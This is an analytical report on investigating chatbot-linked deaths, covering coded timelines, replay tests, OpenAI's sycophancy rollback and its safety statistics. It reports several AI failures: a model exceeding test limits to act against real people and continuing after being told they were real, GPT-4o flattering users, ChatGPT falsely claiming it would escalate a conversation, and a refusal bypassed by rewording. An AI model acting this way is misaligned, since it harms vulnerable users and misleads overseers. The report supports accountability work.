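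### Five ways to release a log

A developer can publish the conversation logs in full or in part, let selected researchers read them, describe them in coded entries, or publish counts of what they contain.

| Form of release | What outsiders learn | Main dangers | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Everything, including tone and gradual changes | Exposes the user and everyone mentioned; may spread methods | Yes |
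| Excerpts | The exact wording of a few replies | The publisher picks them; readers can search for them and find the person | Only against the rest of the log |
| Access for vetted researchers | Whatever the researchers publish | Leaks; the company may pick friendly researchers | The researchers can, and the public has to trust them |
| Coded timeline | The order of events and what each safeguard did | Coding mistakes; may hint at ways round a safeguard | Only if somebody independent also codes the log |
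| Counts | How much happened, and any trend if the counts have dates | Easy to mislead with; hide what happened after each event | No, unless they can see the log |

Publishing the full text of a log is too dangerous as a standard practice, even if the family agrees. Counts are safe but of little use to other developers, as the argument over Adam Raine's log shows. A coded timeline, which describes each important event in standard terms without quoting anyone, keeps most of what another developer needs. But readers have to trust the developer's coding, so the developer should also give vetted researchers access to the log.

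Altman's objection to such access was that the users hadn't consented. A dead user's family could consent on the user's behalf, though imperfectly, and the researchers could promise not to publish anything about the other people in the log. The copyright case shows that OpenAI can technically supply millions of logs under restrictions, although a court had to order it to. One famous log is harder to protect than 20 million obscure ones because removing the user's name doesn't hide their identity, so protecting it would depend mostly on restricting who can read it.

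Moore and colleagues want companies to go further and share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities. They want the data to include borderline cases, in which a conversation looked alarming but nobody reported harm. Those cases would help supply the comparison group their own study lacked. A researcher who sees only logs from people who died can't tell which warning signs also appear in thousands of conversations that end well.

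### A coded timeline of ten events

In an invented case, a 47-year-old woman who owns a bakery uses a general-purpose chatbot for three weeks before she dies by suicide. The left-hand column describes the private record, which combines her chat log with the developer's system records. The right-hand column shows what the developer would publish.

| Private record | Public entry |
|---|---|
| March 2, 9:14 pm. She asks for help with a letter to her bank about the bakery's debts. The chatbot writes it. | Day 1, evening. User asks for practical help and gets it. |
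| March 7, 11:50 pm. She says nobody has listened to her since her husband left. The chatbot replies that it understands her better than her sister does. | Day 6, night. User expresses isolation. Chatbot claims a unique connection. No flag. |
| March 10, 12:20 am. She writes that her daughter would be better off without her. The chatbot gives a crisis line. | Day 9, night. User expresses suicidal thoughts, with no plan. Chatbot refers her to help. Classifier flags the message but sends no alert. |
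| March 10, 12:31 am. She says she is fine and asks about sourdough. The chatbot answers. | Eleven minutes later. User changes the subject. Chatbot does not check on her again. |
| March 16, 10:05 pm. She asks about a way to die and gives a harmless-sounding reason. The chatbot refuses. | Day 15, evening. User asks for dangerous information and gives an innocent reason. Chatbot refuses. Classifier flags the message. |
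| March 16, 10:14 pm. She asks again and adds details to her story. The chatbot answers part of the question. | Nine minutes later. User repeats the request in other words. Chatbot partly complies. No flag. |
| March 16, 10:15 pm. The system puts the earlier flagged message in the queue for human review. | One minute later. System sends the refused request to human review. |
| March 19, 2:40 pm. A reviewer reads the latest 20 messages, which are about flour prices, and closes the case. | Day 18. Reviewer reads only recent messages and takes no action. |
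| March 23, 1:05 am. She asks for a list of everything her daughter would need to know about the house and the dog. The chatbot writes it and praises her for being organised. | Day 22, night. User appears to prepare for her death. Chatbot helps and praises her. No referral, no flag. |
| March 23, 1:52 am. She thanks the chatbot and logs off. | 47 minutes later. Last message. No action by the system. |

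The public column leaves out her debts, her marriage, her daughter and any method. It replaces dates with day numbers but keeps short intervals, such as the nine minutes between a refusal and an answer, because another developer can test them. It also points to a failure unrelated to the model, in which the reviewer read the wrong part of the conversation four days before her last message, when there was still time to help.

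In one entry, the developer wrote "gives an innocent reason" instead of quoting the exact story, which might help another user get round the same safeguard. The developer could send the exact wording privately to other developers, who need it to fix their own products. The request for a household list looks like preparation for death only because of what happened next. That night, it might have come from a woman planning a holiday, so the developer wrote "appears to" and should label the entry as an interpretation.

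The daughter would probably recognise her mother in the timeline even though strangers wouldn't. The developer should show the timeline to the family before publishing it and correct any mistakes they find. If the family objects to an entry about the mother's state of mind, the developer can usually make it vaguer, but it has much less reason to remove an entry about its own reviewer.

Two people should code the log separately, at least one of them from outside the company, and the developer should report where they disagreed. At ten seconds a message, one person would need 750 hours to read the 270,000 messages in a log as long as Bowen Wan's. Software could pick out the passages that people should read, as Moore and colleagues suggest, but it would miss some. The developer should say how many messages people read and how it chose them.

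## Finding the causes inside the product

The timeline of the bakery owner's conversations shows that the chatbot refused a dangerous request and partly answered it nine minutes later, but not why. The trigger, or the event that set off the failure, was her second, reworded request. Contributing factors made the failure more likely or more harmful, such as the two weeks of friendly conversation before it. A root cause is a condition in the product or the organisation whose removal would have prevented this failure and similar ones. Suppose the developer tested each dangerous request only once, so nobody noticed that the model sometimes answered on the second attempt. That would be a root cause, because better tests would also protect other users who reword a refused request.

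These are causes of the chatbot's failure, which a developer may be able to explain even when it can't explain the user's death. The developer can't tell from the log whether the failure caused her death, but it can give the same conversation to the same model again and count how often the model fails in the same way. Likewise, nobody may ever know whether the taper killed Bowen Wan, but OpenAI could test how readily GPT-4o approves of a patient changing her own dose after hours of conversation.

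### From the reply to the release decision

An investigation starts with the model's reply and works back through the classifier, human review, product policy and the decision to release the model. OpenAI's August 2025 statement that safeguards weaken in long conversations describes how the model's replies change, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's training allowed this or why nothing else caught it.

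| Layer | Question left open | Where OpenAI could look |
|---|---|---|
| Model reply | Did training include enough long conversations? | Training data |
| Classifier | Does it score each message alone or the whole conversation? | Classifier settings and scores |
| Human review | Would a long, worsening conversation have reached a reviewer? | Review queue |
| Product policy | Why did the chat stay open after repeated signs of danger? | Policy documents and emails |
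| Release decision | Did anyone test long conversations before release, and what did they find? | Test results and launch approvals |

The classifier is the easiest layer to check because it normally gives the same message the same score every time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, with Brooks's permission. In May 2025, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, which he later realised was false. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. Those tools were run on the finished log, so the flags don't prove that the same tools were running in May. If they were, the classifier worked and the failure came after it flagged the messages.

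Brooks also asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", which Adler lists among its false promises. An investigator who read only the chat might conclude that a person had reviewed it, so the developer has to check its system records too.

Product policy can be the cause even when the software and the staff work as the company intended. OpenAI decided that the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats did not meet its threshold for telling the police. According to The Decoder, that threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others." The attack came about eight months after OpenAI banned the account. If the staff applied the rule correctly, retraining them would not help, and the company should say whether it still thinks a threat has to be imminent before it tells the police.

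Sometimes the cause is that the company didn't build a safeguard someone had proposed. In March 2025, researchers published a study by an MIT lab and OpenAI with troubling findings about heavy ChatGPT users. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. But they weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how severe the effects had been on some users. The colleagues may have been right about the study, but a break reminder takes little effort and doesn't need strong evidence. Someone who read only the conversation logs wouldn't learn that anyone had suggested one.

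### The people who read the chats

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Given such a backlog, a company that says its staff review dangerous conversations tells the public very little unless it also says how quickly they do it. A general backlog doesn't, however, show what happened to any particular chat.

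A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. Suppose 20 reviewers each read 150 chats a day, or 3,000 in total, while the classifier flags 3,300. The backlog grows by 300 a day and reaches 18,000 after 60 days. If the reviewers read chats in the order they arrive, a chat flagged that day waits six days. Every reviewer may be working well, so "a reviewer saw the chat too late" would be true but would not identify the root cause. The company could hire more reviewers, put the most dangerous chats first, or improve the classifier to flag fewer harmless ones. Its public account should give the time between the flag and the review in this case and the typical time that week, since neither figure reveals anything about the user.

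The bakery owner's chat waited nearly three days for review, and the reviewer then read only the latest 20 messages and closed the case. The developer could test whether the reviewer was careless by mixing a disguised copy of the chat into other reviewers' queues. If eight out of ten also close the case, the more likely cause is a review screen that shows the wrong messages.

### How OpenAI explained a bad update

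OpenAI has explained one of its release decisions in far more detail than it has explained any user's death. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

During training, OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Each reply gets several scores, for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been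 limiting sycophancy.

Several checks before the release could have caught the problem:

- OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
- The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- No test before release measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could stop a launch looked mostly for harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.

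The numbers for the update were favourable, but the testers had doubts. OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had liked it, and now says "this was the wrong call."

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It published the detailed explanation on Friday, May 2. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the other results looked good, and to describe the known limitations of future updates.

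The software developer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first post about the update as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was delighted with the second and compared it to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service breaks down. The comparison is fair, because OpenAI named the decision that went wrong and the warning it had overridden. (The circumstances were easier than after a user's death, though, as OpenAI was explaining a fault that had affected everyone, not answering a family's claim about one person.)

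The weakest part of OpenAI's explanation is the evidence about training. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It didn't describe an experiment, such as training a version without the thumbs-up score to see whether the flattery went away. It also didn't say how many testers had doubts.

The update can't explain Adam Raine's death, which happened two weeks earlier. Removing it didn't end the problem either, since ChatGPT was reinforcing Allan Brooks's delusions in May, after the rollback. OpenAI said its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but it didn't say when those discussions began, which the Raines would want to know.

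### How a replay test works

A replay test can provide the kind of evidence that was missing from OpenAI's explanation. The developer runs a recorded conversation again, many times, to measure how often the model fails, and then changes something to see whether the failures stop. For a chatbot death, the test would work like this:

1. The developer saves the model version, the hidden instructions, anything the chatbot had stored about the user, and the classifier's settings.
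2. It finds the user's last message before the failure and writes down what will count as a failure, before seeing any new replies.
3. It gives the model the conversation up to that message and has it write the next reply. It repeats this 200 times, because a model can answer the same message differently each time.
4. People who don't know which version wrote each reply grade the replies.
5. The developer changes one thing, such as removing the earlier weeks of conversation, and runs another 200 replays.
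6. After fixing the product, it runs the original conversation on the new version.

The developer needs the exact model version the user talked to, because a different one may fail more often, less often or for another reason. If it replays the conversation only on its newest model and gets good answers, it still doesn't know why the user got a bad one. The product's name isn't enough to identify the version. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so Adam Raine may have talked to several versions under the same name.

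A replay tests one reply at a time, because the user is no longer there to respond to it. Software can play the user's part, but from then on the conversation is partly invented. So it's better to start a new replay at each important point in the log than to run one long simulation from the beginning.

### What 200 replays can show

Suppose the old version partly answers the bakery owner's reworded request in 6 of 200 replays. After a fix, the new version refuses every time.

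| Version | Failures | Observed rate | What the true rate could plausibly be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 6 of 200 | 3% | About 1.1% to 6.4% (95% interval) |
| Fixed | 0 of 200 | 0% | Up to about 1.5% |

Even if the fixed version gives 200 safe replies in a row, it may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate were 1.5%, the chance of that result would be 0.985 to the 200th power, or about 5%. Higher rates would make the result even less likely, so 1.5% is roughly the highest plausible rate. Dividing three by the number of replays without a failure approximates this upper limit. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 safe replies in a row.

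The fix probably still helped. If it had made no difference, the chance of all six failures falling among the old version's replies would have been about 1 in 66.

Even a 3% failure rate is a serious risk because people in distress may ask again. If a user makes 30 similar requests and each has a 3% chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The low rate also helps explain why the developer missed the fault, since a safety test that asked the question once would have had a 97% chance of getting a safe answer. If the model had failed in 160 of the 200 replays, almost any test of that situation would have found the problem, and the developer would have to explain why it hadn't run one or had ignored the result.

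A company that says "we replayed the conversation and the new model responded safely" should say how many times it ran the replay, because one safe reply is almost no evidence.

### Two accounts of the same incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, have used replay tests to investigate an incident in which nobody died. In July 2026, AISI was testing AI models' hacking skills when some of the models took actions against real people uninvolved in the test. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of the actions.

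UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week after the discovery, named several causes, including AISI's own choices. The model had pursued its task too persistently, and AISI had left internet access open, set some of the tasks incorrectly, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The report noted that the incorrect tasks did not fully explain the misbehaviour, because it sometimes occurred when the task was set correctly. It also listed what had limited the damage, such as a person outside the test who spotted the danger. A chatbot developer should also report which safeguards worked, so that other companies can copy them.

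On October 23, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) separates that behaviour from the faults in the test environment, which should have prevented harm whatever the model did. Similarly, a chatbot developer shouldn't use the model's bad reply to excuse a classifier that failed to block it.

For AISI's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the recorded run from just before the most serious action, using a simulation so that the model couldn't affect anyone. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person it was about to target was real and unconnected with the test. The model carried on in every sample. When they also added an explicit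 instruction not to go ahead, it carried on in 3 of 25.

This is useful evidence about the cause. If the model had acted only because it didn't know the person was real, the extra information should have stopped it. The instruction did usually stop it, failing in 3 of 25 samples (12%), but that is too few samples for a precise rate. The 95% interval is about 3% to 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly about the person and the limits of the test. It often replied that going ahead would harm a real person, but when left to continue the task in the same circumstances, it went ahead. After a user's death, asking a chatbot how it would handle a conversation like the user's would give the company poor evidence of what the chatbot actually does.

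Anthropic had made a related mistake in its account of some separate incidents. In July 2026, it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic published a correction about six weeks later, in September. After running replay tests, it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed. A developer writing about a death could likewise publish an explanation quickly and correct it in public later, if it labelled the first account as preliminary.

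The paired reports also show readers where the investigators disagree. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside AISI's report. The two organisations discussed their findings but did separate analyses. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found newer models misbehaved much less. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models had recognised they were being tested. If AISI hadn't published its own report, readers might have seen only the more flattering explanation.

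The two organisations also shared sensitive records by letting a small number of researchers on each side read the full transcripts and showing a larger group redacted versions. AISI is giving access to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a third review. A chatbot developer could use the same arrangement for a dead user's log, with the family's agreement.

AISI could not determine every cause because it had no access to Anthropic's training data. It suspects that the training favoured finishing tasks too strongly, but calls its evidence for this relatively indirect. Anthropic had the data when it investigated its own incidents, and still found no single root cause. Its researchers are trying to study what happens inside a model as it writes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need for this kind of forensic work and for clear public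 explanations of the causes. The method has so far given only weak evidence about the incidents Anthropic examined, so a developer shouldn't delay its account of a death in the hope that this method will identify the cause.

### Whether there is one root cause

One objection to root-cause analysis is that it reduces a complicated event to a single simple story. Investigators can always ask "why?" once more, so they can stop wherever it suits them. A company might stop at the user's cover story, while a family's lawyer might stop at an executive's decision to release the model early. Hindsight makes this worse, because odd messages look like warnings once everyone knows how the conversation ended.

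The objection is right about accounts that name one cause and offer no test of it. But investigators can test several explanations, including combinations of them. In the bakery owner's case, the developer might suspect both the long conversation and the innocent reason she gave for her request. Six failures are too few to separate these causes, so suppose it runs 2,000 replays of each version:

| Conversation given to the model | Failures in 2,000 replays | Rate |
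|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 60 | 3% |
| Without the earlier two weeks | 14 | 0.7% |
| Without the innocent reason | 10 | 0.5% |
| Without either | 8 | 0.4% |

The model failed mainly when a user had been talking to it for weeks and also offered a harmless-sounding explanation. Removing either condition prevents most of the failures, so neither is the sole cause. The developer can't stop users from making up explanations, but it can train the model on long conversations that contain them. The differences between 14, 10 and 8 could easily be chance, and the developer should say so instead of ranking the causes.

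This method doesn't work for every layer, because nobody can rerun a meeting to find out whether a different manager would have delayed the launch. For such decisions, the evidence is what people wrote at the time, such as a tester's warning or the reasons for overruling it. The developer should quote or summarise those records with their dates, and let someone from outside the company check that it hasn't left out the awkward ones.

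## Showing what was changed and whether it worked

Once a developer knows why its chatbot gave the bakery owner a dangerous answer, it can change four things. It can rewrite its policy, the written rules for how the chatbot should behave. It can retrain the model, or adjust the classifier to catch more messages. It can also change the rest of the product by adding parental controls, age checks or alerts to a trusted friend. "We have strengthened our safeguards" could refer to any of these changes, and each needs different evidence. For example, people can read a new rule for themselves, but they need test results to know whether the model follows it.

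A new rule may not affect a model for some time. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI published the first draft of its rulebook on May 8 and said it intended to use the draft to guide the people who train its models. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that OpenAI had yet to implement the rules in that form. GPT-4o came out five days after the draft, so readers can't tell from the rulebook's date which rules shaped that model.

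### What OpenAI has changed since 2024

OpenAI has announced most of its changes in dated posts. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the Raines sued, laid out a plan for the next 120 days. That December, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new rules for teenagers. The table lists the main changes that affect users in distress.

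| Date | Change | Kind | What OpenAI published about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | First Model Spec | Written policy | Full text |
| February 12, 2025 | Revised Model Spec, with the self-harm rules rearranged | Written policy | Full text |
| August 2025 | Reminders to take a break | Product | Description |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default model | Model | "More than 25%" fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o |
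| August 26, 2025 | Work on the thresholds for blocking content | Classifier | No figures or completion date |
| September 29, 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts to parents | Product | Description |
| October 3, 2025 | GPT-5 update on distress | Model | Several test results |
| By October 27, 2025 | Sensitive chats moved to safer models | Product | No separate results |
| October 27, 2025 | Model Spec asks for more attention to indirect signs of suicide risk | Written policy | Full text |
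| December 18, 2025 | Model Spec rules for under-18s | Written policy | Full text |
| January 2026 | Automatic estimates of users' ages | Product | The kinds of signals used |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o retired from ChatGPT | Model | Date |
| May 7, 2026 | Trusted Contact, an alert for adults | Product | Description and a target review time |
| May 14, 2026 | Notes on earlier signs of danger | Model and product | Percentage gains without starting rates |
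| August 18, 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Product | Description |

OpenAI has said the least about its classifier. Outsiders don't know when the company finished adjusting the thresholds or how many additional dangerous messages the classifier now blocks.

The alerts filled a gap, since in August 2025 OpenAI had described no human review of self-harm cases. A month later, it said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that a small team would review signs that a teenager might be considering self-harm and alert a linked parent to acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extends this to adults who nominate somebody. OpenAI aims to review each case within an hour, and the alert contains no chat details. But an alert can only reach someone if the family has linked its accounts or the user has named a contact. OpenAI hasn't said how many people have done so, and in February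 2026 it reported only "encouraging engagement from families".

### The dispute over the self-harm rules

In October 2025, the Raines amended their lawsuit to argue that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules twice before Adam died. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* cites July 2022 guidelines that required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that." In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that in mental health conversations the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it left suicide off its list of "disallowed content" and covered it under "Take extra care in risky situations". The family's lawyers say OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking, and they now accuse it of intentional misconduct.

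eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* reports that OpenAI declined to discuss the details. But OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If so, it had stopped training ChatGPT to give a bare refusal more than a year before it changed the written rule.

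The wording of the rules also supports OpenAI more than the complaint suggests. The 2022 rule applied to content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't obviously include a person saying he feels suicidal. According to TIME, the May 2024 rules also banned encouraging self-harm. The February 2025 edition kept that ban, ranked it above the instruction to stay in the conversation, and gave a refusal as the correct answer to a question about methods (OpenAI, 2025). In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, the family's side claims that ChatGPT could help "as long as death wasn't happening that very moment", which the published rules did not allow.

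The Raines have a much better argument about staying in the conversation. By February 2025, OpenAI's wording was "never change or quit", and it listed changing the subject as a violation. Such a rule makes sense because someone who finally confides in a chatbot and gets "I can't answer that" may feel rejected. But the rules on self-harm and mental health set no point at which ChatGPT should stop and leave the matter to a person, and they were better suited to someone having one bad evening than to a boy who came back every night for months.

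The evidence that the February change affected Adam is weak. According to the summary, the share of his chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April. But his state of mind was getting worse over those months anyway, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when a model trained on the new rules reached him. OpenAI could say which version of GPT-4o it first trained on each edition of the rules, and run the same self-harm test on the versions before and after each change.

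Outsiders can do some of this work themselves because OpenAI keeps dated editions of its rulebook online, such as the October 27 edition of the *Model Spec* (2025). *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to test whether 16 models followed their developers' published rules. Outsiders would struggle to run such a test on a model version that its developer has withdrawn.

### Testing the figures of October 2025

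OpenAI published its most detailed evidence in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

This figure measures how many people may need help, not how often ChatGPT fails them. It also depends on an imperfect detector. If 0.10% of users really show such signs, a detector that catches nine in ten of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else would report 0.15%. Two in five of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem but doesn't give the detector's error rates.

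The company also estimated that replies falling short of its rules on self-harm and suicide had dropped by 65%. Without a starting rate, readers can't convert this into a number of people. If each of the 1.2 million users received one relevant reply a week, a 65% drop would reduce the number of people receiving replies that fell short from 120,000 to 42,000 if the starting rate was 10%, but from 12,000 to 4,200 if it was 1%. A reply that "falls short" might contain dangerous instructions or just omit a hotline number. OpenAI credits the drop to both added safeguards and the new model, so the figure doesn't show what the retraining achieved.

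In another comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o on hard conversations about suicide and self-harm (n=630). This is more relevant to the Raines, whose son used GPT-4o, but it also gives only the relative drop, which could be from 50% to 24% or from 10% to 4.8%.

The most informative result gives both rates. On more than 1,000 hard conversations, an automated grader found that the new GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's rules 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version of August 15. Failures therefore fell from 23% to 9%:

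(23 − 9) ÷ 23 = 61%

Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large in a test of that size. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, as OpenAI clearly says. Choosing cases that older models handled badly also favours the new model a little, because it may have new weaknesses that the test doesn't cover.

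OpenAI published other scores for the same two versions in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical report released the same day, and 16 days later in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post of October 27, self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Report of October 27, self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
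| Report of October 27, self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
| Report of November 12, self-harm intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | None |
| Report of November 12, self-harm instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 60% |

The reports count replies that aren't unsafe, while the post counts replies that comply with OpenAI's rules, which may be a stricter test. That could explain the difference on October 27, but not why the improvement on self-harm intent disappeared by November. OpenAI had warned that some of its new tests might change, but it didn't say what had changed here. The improvement on instructions is probably real because it appears in both reports, but the improvement on intent is much less certain.

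In November OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on signs of psychosis, mania and delusion, scoring 88.3% against 94.4%. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this result. A developer that announces a fix after a death should keep reporting results from the same test for later versions, because the next update could partly undo the fix.

Clinicians judging the replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but some of that agreement is due to chance. If they approve half of all replies, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement would be 0.42 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they approve 80% of replies, chance alone produces 68% agreement, and the corrected range falls to 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI didn't say what the clinicians disagreed about. If it was mostly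 tone, the disagreement would matter little, but if it was whether replies were dangerous, a compliance score of 91% would mean much less.

### Danger that builds up slowly

In May 2026 OpenAI addressed requests that look harmless without earlier context, like the bakery owner's request for a household list. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

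In tests of long single conversations, safe replies "improved by 50%" in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases about harming others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively.

An improvement of 50% could mean that the rate of safe replies rose from 20% to 30%, which cuts failures by an eighth, or from 60% to 90%, which cuts them by three-quarters. The rate can't exceed 100%, so if it grew by half, it must have started at 67% or less, a limit OpenAI didn't mention. (If OpenAI meant percentage points, it started at 50% or less.) So before the update, ChatGPT failed to give the intended safe reply in at least a third of these hard cases.

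Seven months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, even in hard cases. Both results can be right, because the tests differed and the newer one focused on danger that emerged gradually. But a reader who saw only the 95% figure would have thought OpenAI had nearly solved the problem it admitted in August 2025.

OpenAI also checked for side effects, as other developers should. It found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and an incorrect summary could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to a user who had never been in danger.

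### What outside testers found

On the day the Raines sued, a medical journal published a study of how three popular chatbots answered questions about suicide. The chatbots generally avoided answering the riskiest questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still lead to harm, according to Ortutay (2025). That November, Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit, found chatbots better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still poor at recognising other mental health conditions.

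Common Sense Media then tested ChatGPT before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts that testers ran between July and September. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The testers ran these 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

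| What ChatGPT's reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |

ChatGPT generally refused to provide self-harm methods, and the reviewers judged much of its advice clinically sound. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 prompts and less likely to be chance. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model over the summer, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. Still, the results show no clear overall improvement in crisis referrals after a launch advertised as safer.

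The testers also created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents and, posing as teenagers, talked openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the accounts had been linked for longer, but Common Sense Media didn't say how many.

It concluded that alerts depend on weeks of worrying messages, because the only four alerts it received came from accounts with a long history. That's a plausible guess based on very few alerts. The accounts that produced alerts were also on a paid plan, while the new accounts were on the free plan, so the plan might matter as well.

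Age estimation did no better in a test that used accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies but never turned on the teen protections. The system may need more than a week to estimate a user's age, and if so, parents need to know how long it takes.

Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety, so it may judge harshly. But it also advised OpenAI on the 2025 parental controls, and Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* discloses that the institute behind the tests takes money from industry. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s “ChatGPT for Teens” Is an “Unsafe” Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

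Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared several companies' products in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They simulated 960 conversations with people in a suicidal crisis, each 20 turns long. GPT-5.5 was among the safest, with an average of 2.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 12.0 to 17.4 for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Still, 48.3% of GPT-5.5's conversations contained at least one harmful behaviour. Another OpenAI model graded the conversations. Six experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour, but not the model's grades. The researchers released their data and code, so others can redo the grading.

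### Five facts that make a fix checkable

After a death, a developer that says it has fixed a fault should publish:

- **The date the change reached users.** OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on August 18, 2026, but they didn't work until September 10. For 23 days, a parent who had read the announcement might have relied on an alert that didn't exist.
- **The versions before and after.** Liao and colleagues point out that companies update chatbots without public version numbers, so a later tester can't tell whether the product is still the same.
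- **The starting rate.** "Failures fell from 230 to 90 in 1,000 conversations" is much more useful than "failures fell by 61%".
- **The test set.** Readers need to know how many conversations it contains, how the developer chose them, who or what graded the replies, and what counted as a failure.
- **An outside tester.** Somebody independent should choose some of the conversations and publish the results, including bad ones.

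OpenAI gave the first three facts and part of the fourth for its result of 77% to 91%. It gave no starting rates for its May 2026 results and named the model for only some of them.

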